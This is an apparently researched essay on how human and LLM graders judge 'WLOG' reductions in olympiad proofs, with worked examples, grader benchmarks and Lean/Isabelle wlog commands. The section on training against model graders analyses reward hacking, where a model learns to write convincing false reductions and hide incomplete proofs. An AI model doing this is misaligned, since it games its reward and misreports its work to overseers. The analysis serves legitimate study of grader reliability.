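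Few published standards mention WLOG steps by name. Exceptions include the one-point penalty in the grading scheme for the polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and the warning about ties on the Art of Problem Solving wiki. Most other guidance addresses omitted cases and unexplained steps in general, which covers both false reductions and unproved ones.

### Is the reduction true?

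The grader usually has to find the transformation behind a WLOG step, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has a true symmetry that is easy to doubt. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given n ≥ 3, every point (a, b) with positive integer coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1 must lie on at least one of n different lines. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

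The points form a right-angled triangle with n points along each edge. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) first shows that for n ≥ 4 one of the lines must run along an edge. The three edges contain 3(n − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along an edge passes through at most two of them, so n such lines would cover at most 2n, which is too few. Removing the edge line, which is never sunny, leaves the same problem for n − 1. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where three lines have to cover six points.

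The awkward part of the usual proof is showing that there can't be exactly two sunny lines. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader calls this part a mess, and another replies that there are "WLOG only three options" for the line that isn't sunny. Suppose this line is vertical.

- If it is x = 1, the points (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1) remain. Any two of them lie on a line that isn't sunny, so two sunny lines can cover at most two of the three.
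- If it is x = 2 or x = 3, the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) are still uncovered. They all lie on one vertical line, so again two sunny lines can cover at most two of them.

But a line that isn't sunny can also be horizontal or diagonal. Swapping a and b turns horizontal lines into vertical ones. No rotation or reflection of the triangle turns diagonal lines into vertical ones, because the diagonal edge is longer than the other two. A grader who considers only rotations and reflections would conclude that the proof discards the diagonal case.

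The map that repairs the proof takes (a, b) to (a, n + 2 − a − b). The new second coordinate is at least 1 because a + b ≤ n + 1, and the new coordinates add up to n + 2 − b, which is at most n + 1. So the map keeps points of the triangle inside the triangle, and applying it twice returns each point to where it started. It is affine, so it takes lines to lines. It sends each vertical line to itself and exchanges the horizontal line y = c with the diagonal line x + y = n + 2 − c. Sunny lines therefore stay sunny, and any diagonal line becomes horizontal, after which the swap makes it vertical.

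This map is not a congruence, because the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) are at distance 1 but their images (1, n) and (2, n − 1) are at distance √2. That doesn't matter here, because the problem involves only which points lie on which lines and three particular directions. If the definition of "sunny" had excluded only horizontal and vertical lines, the same map would turn some non-sunny lines into sunny ones.

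Chen deals with this in one sentence by drawing the grid as an equilateral triangle and remarking that this does not affect the problem. The three excluded directions are then parallel to the sides, and the symmetries are ordinary rotations and reflections. A grader who still has doubts can check the diagonal lines directly. The line x + y = 4 leaves (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and any other diagonal line leaves the three points on x + y = 4, so the two arguments above apply here too.

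Even an expert can reject a valid reduction. Raimi (2000), a mathematician at the University of Rochester, explains "without loss of generality" using the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet at a point. He writes that a proof may place A at (0, 0) and B at (b, 0) because a rigid motion can bring any triangle into that position. If the proof also placed C at (b, b), the writer "could be called to order", because the triangle would then have a right angle.

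The reduction is valid here because affine maps let the writer place all three vertices in a proof about medians. Rigid motions can't justify it, and Raimi's objection would be decisive for many other theorems about triangles. A grader could fairly take off points if the writer gave no reason for the reduction, but would be wrong to say that the proof covers only right-angled triangles.

### Does a true reduction need a justification?

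Some reductions are so standard that nobody expects a reason. In his solution to Problem 2 of the same olympiad, Chen assumes WLOG, without explanation, that the vertices of a triangle run anticlockwise. The assumption is valid because reflecting the figure reverses their direction. For less familiar steps, the penalty depends on how much the writer left out. Under HBCSE's *INMO 2014 marking scheme* (2014), for India's national olympiad, contestants lose a few points for writing "clearly it follows" when the justification takes a couple of non-trivial steps.

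INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for judges of model-written proofs, has a sharper rule. As in the Open Proof Corpus, a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A proof loses 1 point for skipping a step that follows without much reasoning, so an otherwise correct proof still passes. But it fails if a step is described as trivial and it isn't immediately obvious why. Whether a missing justification fails the proof can therefore depend on how obvious the judge finds the symmetry. A judge who pictures the sunny-line problem on an equilateral grid might pass a proof that another judge, looking at the right-angled grid, would fail.

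UKMT's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers' report* (2025) describes a mild and a severe penalty, both on the same problem, for true assumptions left unproved. In the problem, an 11 × 11 grid is cut into ten L-shaped pieces and a single square by repeatedly removing the top row and left column as one piece. Contestants must count the ways to reassemble the grid with the single square in the third row and third column.

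If one places the pieces from largest to smallest, each must go in a corner of the square that is still empty. Two of the ten must go on the left and two at the top. There are 45 ways to choose each pair, and the choices are independent, so the answer is 45 × 45 = 2025.

Contestants who used the independence without mentioning it lost little. Many others assumed without proof that the pieces are always nested, meaning that the smallest few always form a square. This assumption is also true, but the markers penalised the missing proof heavily, and many solutions with the correct answer scored less than half marks. It isn't clear why the pieces should be nested if you work outwards from the single square. In an infinite version of the problem, where one L-shape of every size covers the whole plane, they need not be.

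Graders sometimes want a reason mainly as evidence that the writer has one. UKMT's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2024 Markers' report* (2024) describes a problem from the previous year in which contestants needed the fact that 1 + 2 + ... + n is odd when n = 4k + 1. Although anyone can confirm this from the formula n(n + 1)/2, markers refused the bare statement because the contestant might have spotted a pattern and be bluffing. They accepted almost any sign that the contestant was not bluffing.

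Raimi's explanation comes from a dispute in 2000 over what a bare "WLOG" means to the reader. He was writing to the *Journal for Research in Mathematics Education* about an article by Leone Burton and Candia Morgan on how mathematicians write. In the passages he quotes, Burton and Morgan list "without loss of generality" with expressions such as "clearly" and "it suffices to consider the case". They read all of these as signs that the argument has a gap and that the author is claiming authority and expects readers to accept their word.

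Raimi replies that the phrase is a technical term, no more a claim to authority than "Let x be an element of G". Readers who can fill in the step save time, and the others learn that they are only missing some information and needn't think themselves obtuse. How much a writer may leave out depends on the audience, and Raimi would expect a longer explanation for a high-school student. But he insists that the path back to first principles must always be visible.

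Both sides agree that the text omits something. Raimi's defence assumes that the writer could supply the missing part. That is a fair assumption about a mathematician writing for colleagues, but a less safe one about a contestant under time pressure. If a model skips a step or calls it trivial, INSAIT's guide tells judges to assume that the model doesn't know how to derive it, because the models' instructions forbid both.

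This is strict, but some evidence supports it. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem, all but five of them from o3. If models so rarely admit failure on a whole problem, a confident "WLOG" is weak evidence that the model could justify the step.

### How serious is the discarded case?

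Olympiad graders mostly avoid middling scores. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, explains that an essentially solved problem usually gets 5 to 7 points out of 7 and an unsolved one 0 to 2. A mistake that is easy to patch loses 1 point, and a more significant but still easily fixed one loses 2. British markers do much the same on a 10-point scale, deducting points for omitted cases if the solution is essentially complete. So a grader who finds a false reduction has to decide whether the rest of the proof still amounts to a solution.

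Graders seldom deduct much for missing a small exceptional case. In one problem from the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, a competition that Chen's guidance was written for, contestants must find all n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. A solution whose only error is to miss n = 1 loses no points. In one of the 2024 British problems, contestants who missed n = 3 or n = 4 could still score highly, though not get full marks. Under marking notes from Georg Mohr, a Danish olympiad site, a geometry solution loses 1 point if it doesn't separately treat the case where two points coincide.

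At the other extreme, the discarded case may contain all the difficulty. In one problem from the IMC, an international competition for university students, the task is to place an infinite chessboard with squares of side less than 1 over finitely many given points so that each point lies inside a white square. A complete solution that covers only points with rational coordinates earns 2 marks out of 10.

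The case where all the coordinates are rational is easy. Let M be a common denominator of the coordinates, choose squares of side 1/(2M), and centre a white square on the origin. Every given point is then the centre of a white square. A writer can't reduce the general case to this one just by noting that every point has rational points arbitrarily close to it. Closer approximations generally need larger denominators, which make the squares smaller, so the original points may still fall outside the white squares.

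The argument would work if every coordinate were within 1/(4M) of a multiple of 1/M. The official solution uses Dirichlet's theorem on simultaneous approximation to show that such an M exists. Rational points don't require the theorem, so the false reduction would leave out the part of the problem that needs it.

In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2025) describes a similar split in a problem he helped mark. A snail must cross a grid from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, with no two in the same column, and meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start. The official solution has two cases, depending roughly on whether the first monster is at the edge of the grid. If it isn't, the snail can try to pass it on either side, and the single monster in the next row can block only one side.

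The idea for the easier case, where the first monster is not at the edge, earned 1 point out of 7, and most solutions got 0, 1 or 7. A proof that began "WLOG, the first monster is not at the edge" would probably have got the 1 point. Reflecting the grid justifies assuming that a monster at the edge is at the left edge, but it can't move the monster away from the edge.

These examples suggest that a short repair should mean a small deduction, but it doesn't always. One of the 2025 British problems asks for all real solutions of

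x² + 2yz = 4, y² + 2zx = 4, z² + 2xy = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (x − y)(x + y − 2z) = 0. Many contestants divided by x − y, which discards the case x = y. One more line rules out that case, since subtracting the second equation from the third then gives (z − x)² = −3, which is impossible for real numbers. The contestants had found every solution, but many got low scores. The markers called the missing case a vital part of the question, because most of the work in this problem is showing that there are no other solutions.

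On a 2024 geometry problem, some contestants concluded that two angles were equal because their sines were equal. Two angles with equal sines can also add up to 180 degrees. That was impossible here because both angles belonged to the same triangle, but contestants who didn't say so were penalized substantially.

So the deduction depends on the discarded case's role in the problem as well as the length of the repair. A solution that assumes a > b > c in a symmetric inequality where ties follow by continuity would probably lose about a point. A solution that assumes a ≥ b ≥ c in the 1983 IMO problem about the sides of a triangle would probably get only 0 to 2 points, because the discarded orders are the only ones that need the triangle condition. Under Chen's guidance, special cases get no credit unless their ideas lead to the full solution or they make up a substantial fraction of all cases.

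Competitions also differ in how strict they are. In 2024, British markers took marks off solutions that depended on an unjustified order of points along a line. A 2019 geometry rubric in Chen's guidance has no deduction for such configuration issues. Chen describes these standards as partly a matter of national culture, so the same false reduction can get different scores in different countries.

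### How well do graders agree?

At the IMO, the host country's coordinators and the leaders of each national team read the solutions in advance and then meet to agree on the marks. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that coordinators work from confidential marking schemes and consult each other to keep marks consistent. At the closing party in 2025, representatives of AI companies with laptops asked coordinators to evaluate model solutions on the spot. The coordinator points out that this was nothing like the actual process, and is sceptical of claims that coordinators verified the results.

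Dekoninck and colleagues measured agreement between judges who had graded the same proofs. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of these. About 43% of all the proofs were correct, so judges who assigned verdicts at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. If each judge makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

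(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%.

This estimate is probably too low for errors that are hard to spot. If both judges miss a false reduction because it reads smoothly, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The judges flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, so these flags would identify only some of the mistakes.

The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from one judge overlooking an error, not from different readings of the instructions. For a WLOG step, this suggests that judges have more trouble noticing a false symmetry than deciding how many points to deduct for it. But two judges who would give a proof 5 and 7 points both mark it correct, so the correct-or-incorrect verdict does not record many disagreements about severity.

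The 90.4% agreement rate covers all kinds of error, so it doesn't show how reliably judges detect a false reduction. The sample contains roughly 50 disagreements, few enough for someone to read them all and count those about a claimed symmetry. That count would still leave out the false reductions that both judges accepted.

Partway through the project, the judges also began receiving a summary of each proof by o4-mini, which pointed out possible logical gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often the judges' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's own, and found no significant difference before and after the change. This makes it less likely that the judges adopted the model's opinion, but it doesn't show whether the summaries helped them catch unjustified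 symmetry claims.

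## Why do model graders accept false reductions, and what follows when their verdict is the reward?

A grader can check every line after a WLOG step without checking the step itself. In the clearest documented case, an IneqMath solution assumed y = z = 1 "without loss of generality" and still reached the correct constant, C = 4/27, in the bound x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C for x, y and z between 0 and 1.

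A final-answer check would accept this solution. An appendix to *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* shows that IneqMath's "logical-gap judge", a model grader that looks for unjustified claims and skipped steps, accepted the reasoning too. It explained that the solution finds the maximum on [0, 1], checks all the critical points and makes no unsupported nontrivial claim. But [0, 1] is the range of x alone, and the problem has three variables, so this explanation already assumes the reduction.

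The judge also missed the error in the last line, where the solution ignores the maximum it found, 0, and drops the minus sign from the minimum, −4/27. This error and the false reduction happen to cancel. At the true maximum, y = 0 and z = 1, so the expression is x²(1 − x). Replacing x by 1 − x gives x(1 − x)², which is the special case without its minus sign. If the problem had x² in place of the first x, the same two errors would give 1/16 instead of the correct constant, 27/256.

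The expert who reviewed this example concluded that the judge assesses the deductions within a case but not whether the case is a valid choice. A grader that reads line by line can easily make this mistake, because the first line of the proof is an assumption, and assumptions don't have to follow from anything. A proof by cases also contains lines such as "assume that x ≤ y", which are harmless if the proof later covers x > y. To find the gap, a grader has to remember what the assumption excluded and notice that the proof never covered it.

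### A gap between two judges

The judges' instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told the logical-gap judge to ignore "toy cases, extreme values, or special substitutions used to infer inequality direction". A separate grader, the toy-case judge, handles those. Setting y = z = 1 is a special substitution, so the logical-gap judge might have ignored it.

The judge gave a different reason, though, and the experts had expected it to reject the proof. A model's stated reason isn't always what produced its verdict, so removing the instruction and grading the proof again would be a better test. The researchers don't report doing this. They also don't report the toy-case judge's verdict on this proof, which matters because a solution counts as correct only if every judge accepts it.

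The toy-case judge has made the same kind of mistake, and its instructions can't explain it. The researchers had told it to reject solutions that infer the direction of an inequality from "symmetric/equal values". One problem asks for the largest C such that

(a² + 1)(b² + 1)(c² + 1) ≥ (ab + bc + ca − abc)² + C·abc

for all nonnegative a, b and c. The solution sets a = b = c = t, which for t > 0 turns the condition into

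C ≤ 6t² − 6t + 3/t + 1/t³.

The right side is smallest at t = 1, where it equals 4, so the solution gives C = 4. The judge accepted this as a general calculus method and found that it used no special case.

The answer is again correct, but it needs an argument that the solution doesn't give. If abc = 0, the value of C doesn't matter and the inequality always holds. Otherwise, let p = a + b + c, q = ab + bc + ca and r = abc, and choose t so that r = t³. The left side minus the square on the right is

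G = 1 + p² − 2pr + 2q(r − 1).

What the solution leaves out is a proof that, for a given r, G is smallest when all three numbers equal t.

1. For positive a, b and c, p is at least 3t, and q lies between √(3pr) and p²/3.
2. If r ≤ 1, G is smallest when q is as large as possible, so G ≥ 1 − 2pr + p²(1 + 2r)/3.
3. If r > 1, G is smallest when q is as small as possible, so G ≥ 1 + p² − 2pr + 2(r − 1)√(3pr).
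4. Both bounds increase with p when p ≥ 3t, and at p = 3t they equal the value of G at a = b = c = t.

"WLOG, a = b = c" would be a valid reduction if the solution included this argument. Because it doesn't, the solution covers only a single line in a three-dimensional domain, and the judge wrongly accepted a careful analysis of that line as a general proof. Both judges run on o4-mini, which claimed in another IneqMath solution that cyclic symmetry forces five variables to be equal.

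### What the judges' scores measure

Both judges did well in the researchers' own test on 80 solutions labeled by experts. The logical-gap judge got three solutions wrong and the toy-case judge seven, giving F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.91, where 1 means no mistakes. A single model that looked for all kinds of error at once agreed poorly with the experts, so dividing the work helped overall.

We can't tell from these scores how well a judge handles false reductions, because the researchers don't report how many of the 80 solutions contained one. If just one did, the logical-gap judge could have missed it and still scored 0.96. The scores are probably also a little too high, since the researchers used the same 80 solutions to choose each judge's model. That choice had a large effect, because the logical-gap judge scored only 0.50 with GPT-4o mini in place of o4-mini.

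### When a broken reduction looks like a missing explanation

A grader can also notice that a reduction is unjustified but treat this as a small omission. Ma and colleagues found this problem in ProofGrader, their best model grader. ProofGrader gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, has it grade each proof five times, and takes the median score. On the 435 proofs in ProofBench, their expert-scored dataset, its average error was 0.926 points out of 7. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

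The researchers then read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. ProofGrader repeatedly treated a false general claim or a broken reduction as "missing justification" and gave partial credit, although the whole method had failed. For example, DeepSeek-R1's proof for a 2024 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad problem relied on a function f(s, t) never being negative, but direct counterexamples show that it can be. ProofGrader also tended to reward elaborate transformations without checking the conditions that make them valid. In geometry, it could overlook that a transformation doesn't preserve circles, in which case proving a claim about circles in the transformed figure doesn't prove it for the original.

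Mistaking a false reduction for a valid but unproved one can change a score completely. In the polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, every degree-k divisor of P with real coefficients has a zero coefficient, and the task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The marking scheme gives 1 point for a complete proof of the case k = 1, which takes two lines. If P had a real root s, then s ≠ 0 because P(0) ≠ 0, so x − s would be a divisor of P with no zero coefficient. This contradicts the hypothesis, so P has no real roots.

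Now suppose a model writes "WLOG, k = 1" above these two lines. This reduction is false. The polynomial (x − 1)(x² + 1) satisfies the hypothesis for k = 2, because its only real quadratic divisors are multiples of x² + 1, which has no x term. It doesn't satisfy the hypothesis for k = 1, because x − 1 has no zero coefficient. An expert would still give about 1 point. But a grader who believed the reduction was correct but unjustified might apply the deduction for a missing justification, which caps the score at 6.

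Ma and colleagues don't count how often ProofGrader made this mistake. Their comparison with experts could also miss some cases, because the experts could consult an AI-generated judgment while scoring. If an expert followed a judgment that missed a false reduction, ProofGrader would be marked correct for missing it too.

### Leniency in university mathematics

Model graders can also be too generous outside competitions. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 272 proof problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts scored the solutions from 0 to 1, and so did seven model graders, using rubrics the experts had refined. Four of the seven inflated scores noticeably, by up to 0.18 on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

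The Llama model passed 90.2% of the solutions, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every solution that the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of those they failed. The graders had to return only a score, with no written analysis, so some might do better if they could work through the proof first.

These averages cover every kind of error, but the general rubric shows how much the score for a false reduction depends on how the grader classifies it. A grader could treat it as a missing edge case and give the proof 0.9, as an early error that affects everything after it and give 0.25, or as a proof of a different statement and give 0.

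The rubrics can give a proof that misses a case a higher score than a complete one. In one problem about a graph (a network of n points in which some pairs are joined), every set of exactly n/2 points has many neighbours. Under the expert rubric, a proof that applies this fact to a larger set without comment gets 0.75. The step is valid, because the larger set contains a set of n/2 points and has at least as many neighbours. The proof therefore loses 0.25 for a valid reduction it didn't prove, whereas a proof that misses an edge case normally loses only 0.1.

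*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) compares 20 models with human graders on 48 expert-graded solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions, part of the Trojan-Bench benchmark, test whether a grader notices subtle errors and takes off the right number of points. Two experts gave the same score 58% of the time and scores within one point of each other 85% of the time.

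The correlation between the experts' scores was 0.89. Their weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76. No model matched the experts' scores that closely on either measure. A new method, in which a model defends each possible score and then rates the defences, improved kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader. The sample had only six problems, but it suggests that human graders still agree with each other more than models agree with them.

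### Grading with and without a reference solution

Much of a model grader's leniency comes from not knowing what a complete proof should contain. Ma and colleagues had six models grade the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows how many excess points each model gave on average, with negative numbers where it was too strict.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
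|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Without help, o3 overscored the worst proofs most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which its scores with and without help differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. One proof, for a 2022 Putnam problem, used an inequality that fails when |aᵢ| > 1. o3 gave it 7 points without help and 1 with help.

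A reference solution can show a grader which cases the problem requires. If the reference treats a ≥ b ≥ c and a ≥ c ≥ b separately, a proof that treats only the first order looks incomplete. A marking scheme can also list "Unjustified WLOG" among the things that earn no points.

But a reference solution may also make a grader too lenient. When Ma and colleagues added one to the marking scheme, all six models gave higher scores, and the average error rose for every model except o3, though sometimes only slightly. This is possibly because a flawed proof can resemble the reference. The reference solution to IneqMath's five-variable problem starts with "WLOG, e is the smallest", which is valid. A flawed proof might start similarly with "WLOG, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d ≥ e", which is not valid for a cyclic expression. This would fit Ma and colleagues' observation that ProofGrader sometimes gives proofs credit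 for following the structure of the marking scheme when their central claim is false.

The benefit also depends on having the right marking scheme. When o3 received a newly generated scheme instead of the one the experts had used, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. A grader has no reference solution for new research results, such as the manuscripts OpenAI posted in October 2026.

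### Selecting proofs with a lenient grader

Even when a grader judges most proofs correctly, a large share of the proofs it accepts can be flawed. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 20 are valid, 30 contain a false reduction, and 50 have obvious errors that the grader always catches. If the grader accepts 95% of the valid proofs and half of those with a false reduction, it accepts 19 valid proofs and 15 flawed ones. It has judged 84 of the 100 proofs correctly, but 44% of those it accepted are flawed. To bring that share below 10% while still accepting 19 valid proofs, it could accept at most two of the 30 with a false reduction.

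Selection has still raised the share of valid proofs from the original 20%. But all the remaining flaws are of the one kind the grader has trouble detecting.

Grading the accepted proofs again would help only if the grader's errors were random. If each false reduction has an independent 50% chance of passing each time, a second round accepts on average 7.5 of the 15 false reductions and about 18 of the 19 valid proofs, so the flawed share falls from 44% to 29%. But the grader might accept the same 15 every time, perhaps because their symmetry claims are worded most confidently. If it also keeps accepting the same 19 valid proofs, the flawed share stays at 44% however many rounds are run.

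ProofGrader's results suggest that most of its errors recur from run to run. If the errors were random and independent, averaging five scores should cut the typical error by more than half, but taking the median of five runs lowered it only from 0.98 to 0.93. Part of the remaining error may come from the experts' scores, since experts don't always agree with each other.

Ma and colleagues also tested how well graders pick the best of several proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. ProofGrader then picked the proof it rated highest for each problem. Its picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best proof for each problem. When proofs were instead selected using o3's labels of correct or incorrect, the average was 2.48.

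The researchers attribute the low figure of 2.48 to the yes-or-no verdict, which can't distinguish an adequate proof that deserves 5 points from an excellent one that deserves 7. That alone would lower the score by at most two points per problem, but the average score is 2.14 points below that of the best available proofs. So on some problems, the yes-or-no grader must also have failed to separate good proofs from bad ones. This matters for training because a verdict of correct or incorrect is the simplest reward to use.

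Some methods that selected a proof by pairwise comparison did worse with more candidates, possibly because a larger pool is more likely to contain a flawed proof that the grader prefers to the valid ones. ProofGrader showed no such decline with up to 16 candidates, but training involves far more attempts and is therefore much more likely to expose a grader's weaknesses.

### When the reward pays for the shortcut

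Unlike selection, which only chooses among proofs that a model already writes, training changes what the model writes. Suppose a careful attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s and receives no reward if it fails, and the model can always write a false reduction instead. With the acceptance rates from the example above, the careful attempt is rewarded with probability 0.95s and the false reduction with probability 0.5. The false reduction therefore has the higher expected reward whenever s is below about 0.53.

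The same reward discourages false reductions on problems that the model usually solves, but encourages them on harder problems, where there is more to learn. With a stricter grader, the reward would encourage them on fewer problems. If the grader accepted only 5% of false reductions, they would earn more reward on average than attempts at a full proof only on problems that the model solves about 5% of the time or less.

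Grading on a scale from 0 to 7 can create the same incentive. In the polynomial problem, a model that proves only the case k = 1 and says so earns 1 point. If the grader accepts an unjustified "WLOG, k = 1" as a correct reduction, adding those words can earn up to five more points. Training would then reward the model for hiding that its proof is incomplete.

The incentive is probably stronger if the grader and the writer are similar models, because they may make the same mistakes about which symmetries hold. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of this even when graders had a reference solution and a marking scheme. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many but was almost unbiased on o3's. DeepSeek-R1 gave its own proofs about one point too many. o3 graded its own proofs slightly too strictly, although its average error was larger on them than on the other two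 models' proofs.

A grader may also become less reliable as the model writing the proofs improves. ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43 points on proofs by two small models, where about 70% of the proofs deserved no points. Its error was about twice as large on the stronger models' proofs in ProofBench, which contain more partly correct arguments and subtler mistakes. So a test on early, weak proofs could make a grader look more reliable than it will be later in training.

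Developers already train models this way. DeepSeek, for instance, used a proof-checking model to provide the reward when training DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025. Ma and colleagues call their selection experiment a first step towards training, but had not yet trained a model with ProofGrader. Ospanov and colleagues trained models on flawed proofs to make them better at grading proofs, not at writing them.

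No one seems to have counted a model's false reductions before and after training on a grader's verdicts, so it is unclear whether this training makes them more or less common. The reward discourages false reductions on some problems and encourages them on others. The grader's scores can't show which effect is larger, because they would rise whether the model learned to write more valid proofs or more convincing false reductions.

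## How can a claimed symmetry be tested?

A grader can test a WLOG reduction with a short procedure based on coverage and transfer.

1. Name the transformation that should carry the other cases into the special case.
2. Apply it to the hypothesis and to the conclusion, and write both results out.
3. Compare them with the originals. The original hypothesis must imply the new one, and the new conclusion must imply the original one.
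4. Check that the allowed transformations can bring every object into the special case, including objects with ties, zeros or negative values.
5. Pick an object outside the special case and test the claim on it with numbers.

Steps 1 to 4 can prove that a reduction is valid. Step 5 can only refute a claim.

Two invented claims show the difference. Let a, b and c be nonnegative with a + b + c = 3, and let

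S = a²b + b²c + c²a and T = ab² + bc² + ca².

The first claim is that S + T ≤ 27/4. Its proof starts "WLOG, a ≤ b ≤ c" and writes s for b + c, which gives

S + T = bc(s − 2a) + as² + a²s.

Since a is the smallest number, s − 2a is not negative, so replacing bc by its upper bound s²/4 cannot decrease the right side. Substituting s = 3 − a then gives 27/4 − (3a/4)(a² − 3a + 3), which is at most 27/4.

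The second claim is that S ≤ 27/8. Its proof also starts "WLOG, a ≤ b ≤ c". With this ordering, S − T = (a − b)(b − c)(a − c) is zero or negative, so S is at most half of S + T and therefore at most 27/8.

| Step | S + T ≤ 27/4 | S ≤ 27/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Swapping two neighbouring variables | The same |
| Hypothesis after swapping a and b | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Conclusion after swapping a and b | Unchanged, with its six terms reordered | T ≤ 27/8 |
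| Coverage | Swaps can sort any triple | The same |
| Numbers at (2, 1, 0) | 6 ≤ 6.75, so it passes | 4 > 3.375, so it fails |

The second proof fails at step 3 because T ≤ 27/8 doesn't imply S ≤ 27/8. If the writer had meant rotations instead of swaps, the proof would pass step 3 but fail step 4, since no rotation puts (2, 1, 0) into increasing order.

### What a numerical test can show

The triple (2, 1, 0) refutes the second claim, so no reduction could prove it. But passing a test at one triple doesn't show that a reduction is valid. Of the 28 triples of nonnegative multiples of 1/2 with sum 3, 21 don't satisfy a ≤ b ≤ c, and only three of those 21 violate the claim, namely (2, 1, 0) and its rotations. A grader who tried (1.5, 1, 0.5) would get S = 3.125 and might wrongly conclude that the reduction was valid.

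Testing the theorem is even less useful when the theorem is true, as it nearly always is in competitions. For example, S ≤ 4 holds for all these triples, so checking them can't turn up a counterexample. The grader can instead test the symmetry by computing S before and after a swap. Swapping a and b at (2, 1, 0) changes S from 4 to 2, so S isn't symmetric.

The test values should all be different, because S and T agree whenever two of the variables are equal. Choosing the values at random makes accidental agreement rare. If each coordinate comes from a fixed set of N numbers, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/N of the points. For three random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, S and T agree about 0.3% of the time.

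A reduction can be valid even if the symmetry test fails, because the ordered case only has to imply the general case. Sorting a triple into decreasing order never lowers S, so an upper bound on S for a ≥ b ≥ c holds for every triple. "WLOG, a ≥ b ≥ c" is therefore valid when proving S ≤ 4, although "by symmetry" would be the wrong reason. A grader who stopped as soon as the two formulas differed would wrongly reject it.

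### The wlog commands in Lean and Isabelle

In a proof assistant, the user must prove what a written "WLOG" leaves to the reader. Lean has a command for this called wlog, documented in Mathlib, a large library of formalised mathematics. The command adds the assumption to the main goal and opens a second goal, where the user must prove the result when the assumption is false and may apply the special case to do so.

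Take the inequality a³ + b³ ≥ a²b + ab² for positive a and b. After the user assumes a ≤ b with wlog, two goals remain:

- Main goal: a and b are positive and a ≤ b. Prove the inequality.
- Reduction goal: a and b are positive and a ≤ b is false. The inequality holds for every positive pair whose first number is at most its second. Prove it for a and b.

In the reduction goal, b is smaller than a, so the user can apply the special case to the pair (b, a). This gives b³ + a³ ≥ b²a + ba², and reordering the terms proves the goal. The special case must be available for every such pair, because a ≤ b is false here and a version limited to the original a and b would not apply. For this reason Lean generalises over all the variables and assumptions by default, though the user can choose which to generalise.

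Suppose a user tries to prove S ≤ 27/8 by assuming a ≤ b ≤ c. In the reduction goal, the triple is in one of the other orders. If b ≤ c ≤ a or c ≤ a ≤ b, a rotation puts it into increasing order without changing S, so the special case applies. But if a > b > c, the only way to sort the triple is to reverse it. The special case for (c, b, a) then gives T ≤ 27/8, which doesn't imply S ≤ 27/8 because S is larger than T in this order. No other argument can prove the goal in this case, because (2, 1, 0) is a counterexample.

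If the bound is 4, the same reduction goal is true. Reversing the triple still gives only a bound on T, but the user can prove the goal in Lean by any other valid argument. So when Lean accepts a wlog step, the remaining cases have a proof, though it may not use symmetry.

Unruh's wlog command for Isabelle works much like Lean's, but its defaults are the opposite. It generalises no variables and keeps no earlier facts unless the user lists them. A user who forgets to generalise a and b can't swap them when justifying the step. Keeping fewer facts makes the justification easier, because the user has to prove each kept fact again for the transformed variables.

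This rule prevents a proof from using a symmetry that an earlier assumption has broken. In the earlier example about right triangles with whole-number sides, a proof defined a as the shorter leg and then assumed "WLOG, a is even". If an Isabelle user keeps the fact that a is the shorter leg, swapping a and b requires a proof that b is the shorter leg, which is false. If the user drops that fact, it is no longer available after the wlog step. Earlier results that may depend on it remain available, but only with the dropped assumption as an extra condition.

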